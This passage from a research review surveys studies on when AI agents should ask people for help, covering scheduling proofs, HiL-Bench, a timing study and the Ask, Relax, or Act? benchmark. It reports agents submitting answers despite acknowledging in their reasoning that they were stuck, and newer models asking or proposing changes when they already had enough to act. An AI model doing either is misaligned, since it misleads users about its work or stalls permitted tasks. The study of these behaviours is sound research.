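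Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work to do can do better by asking a person sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer. If the agent has nothing else to do, it may do better to search its records first.

They also prove that no score based on each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer by searching. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches, because that agent will probably find the answer itself and leave the person free to help with C.

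In tests on 864 groups of three or four tasks, a policy of always asking cost 31% more on average than the best possible policy. The excess was 6% when the person was always available and 60% when the person was available a quarter of the time. Always asking also did worse as the number of tasks grew, and with 48 tasks, a policy that accounted for how the agents delay each other cost 59% less than always asking.

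This supports starting a rescue while asking. The robot can call the ambulance, send its question and search the house for a signed refusal, then withdraw the question if it finds one. But the model leaves out much of what makes emergencies difficult. In the model, every answer is correct, the person's availability in one period is independent of their availability in the next, and no agent acts on a guess, although that is the main alternative to waiting when the resident is on the floor.

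### How well agents judge when to ask

An agent has to notice that it needs help before it can ask a good question. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. These gaps become apparent only as the agent works. The agent can question a simulated person, who gives useful answers only about those details.

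With full information, the models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When details were missing and the models had to decide when to ask, they solved 4–24%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where it asked about 61% of the missing details and solved 39% of the tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the details and solved 5%.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates how much the models' judgement worsened, though 14% is still very low. An agent passes only if it resolves every missing detail, so one with an independent 80% chance of asking about each of four details would ask about all four only 41% of the time.

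In 45% of one category of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Training seems to help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, which improved both its questions and its success rate. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking about programming tasks.

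Gulati and colleagues studied when an answer is most useful. They left something out of the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at different points during the work. On one benchmark, agents succeeded 80% of the time with complete instructions and 40% of the time when they never learned the goal. Agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, but those that learned it 30% of the way through succeeded only 50% of the time. By 70% of the way through, the information no longer helped. Information about which data to use remained useful until about halfway. Some of these comparisons involved very few tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

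They also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, which is much too late for a question about the goal.

Newer models can make the opposite mistake. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested them on 4,320 problems such as choosing an apartment for a group. A model should act if some option is acceptable under every preference that fits the information it has. If the request is feasible but no such option exists, it should ask. If nothing can satisfy the request, it should propose changing the constraints.

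GPT-6-Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it already had enough information to act. These made up half of the problems, so it failed on about 14% of them and less than 1% of the others. Similarly, 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551 errors were on problems where it should have acted.

Unlike the models in HiL-Bench, which asked too little, the models Li and colleagues tested asked or proposed changes too often. The newer models may be more cautious, but the tests also differ. Li and colleagues made the uncertainty clear in the prompt, whereas the agents in HiL-Bench had to discover what was missing. The wording of the prompt also matters. On half of the problems, asking GPT-6-Astra for a precisely specified answer with supporting evidence, such as the best act under each possible preference, raised its accuracy from 92.6% to 97.6%.

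Neither test includes a penalty for each minute the person takes to reply, or the chance that the answer is wrong. Li and colleagues' rule is good for choosing an apartment, where the group can wait a day for an answer. For the resident on the floor, no act is best under both preferences, so a robot that followed the rule strictly would ask the daughter and wait, even though her answer is only 68% accurate and shouldn't change what the robot does.
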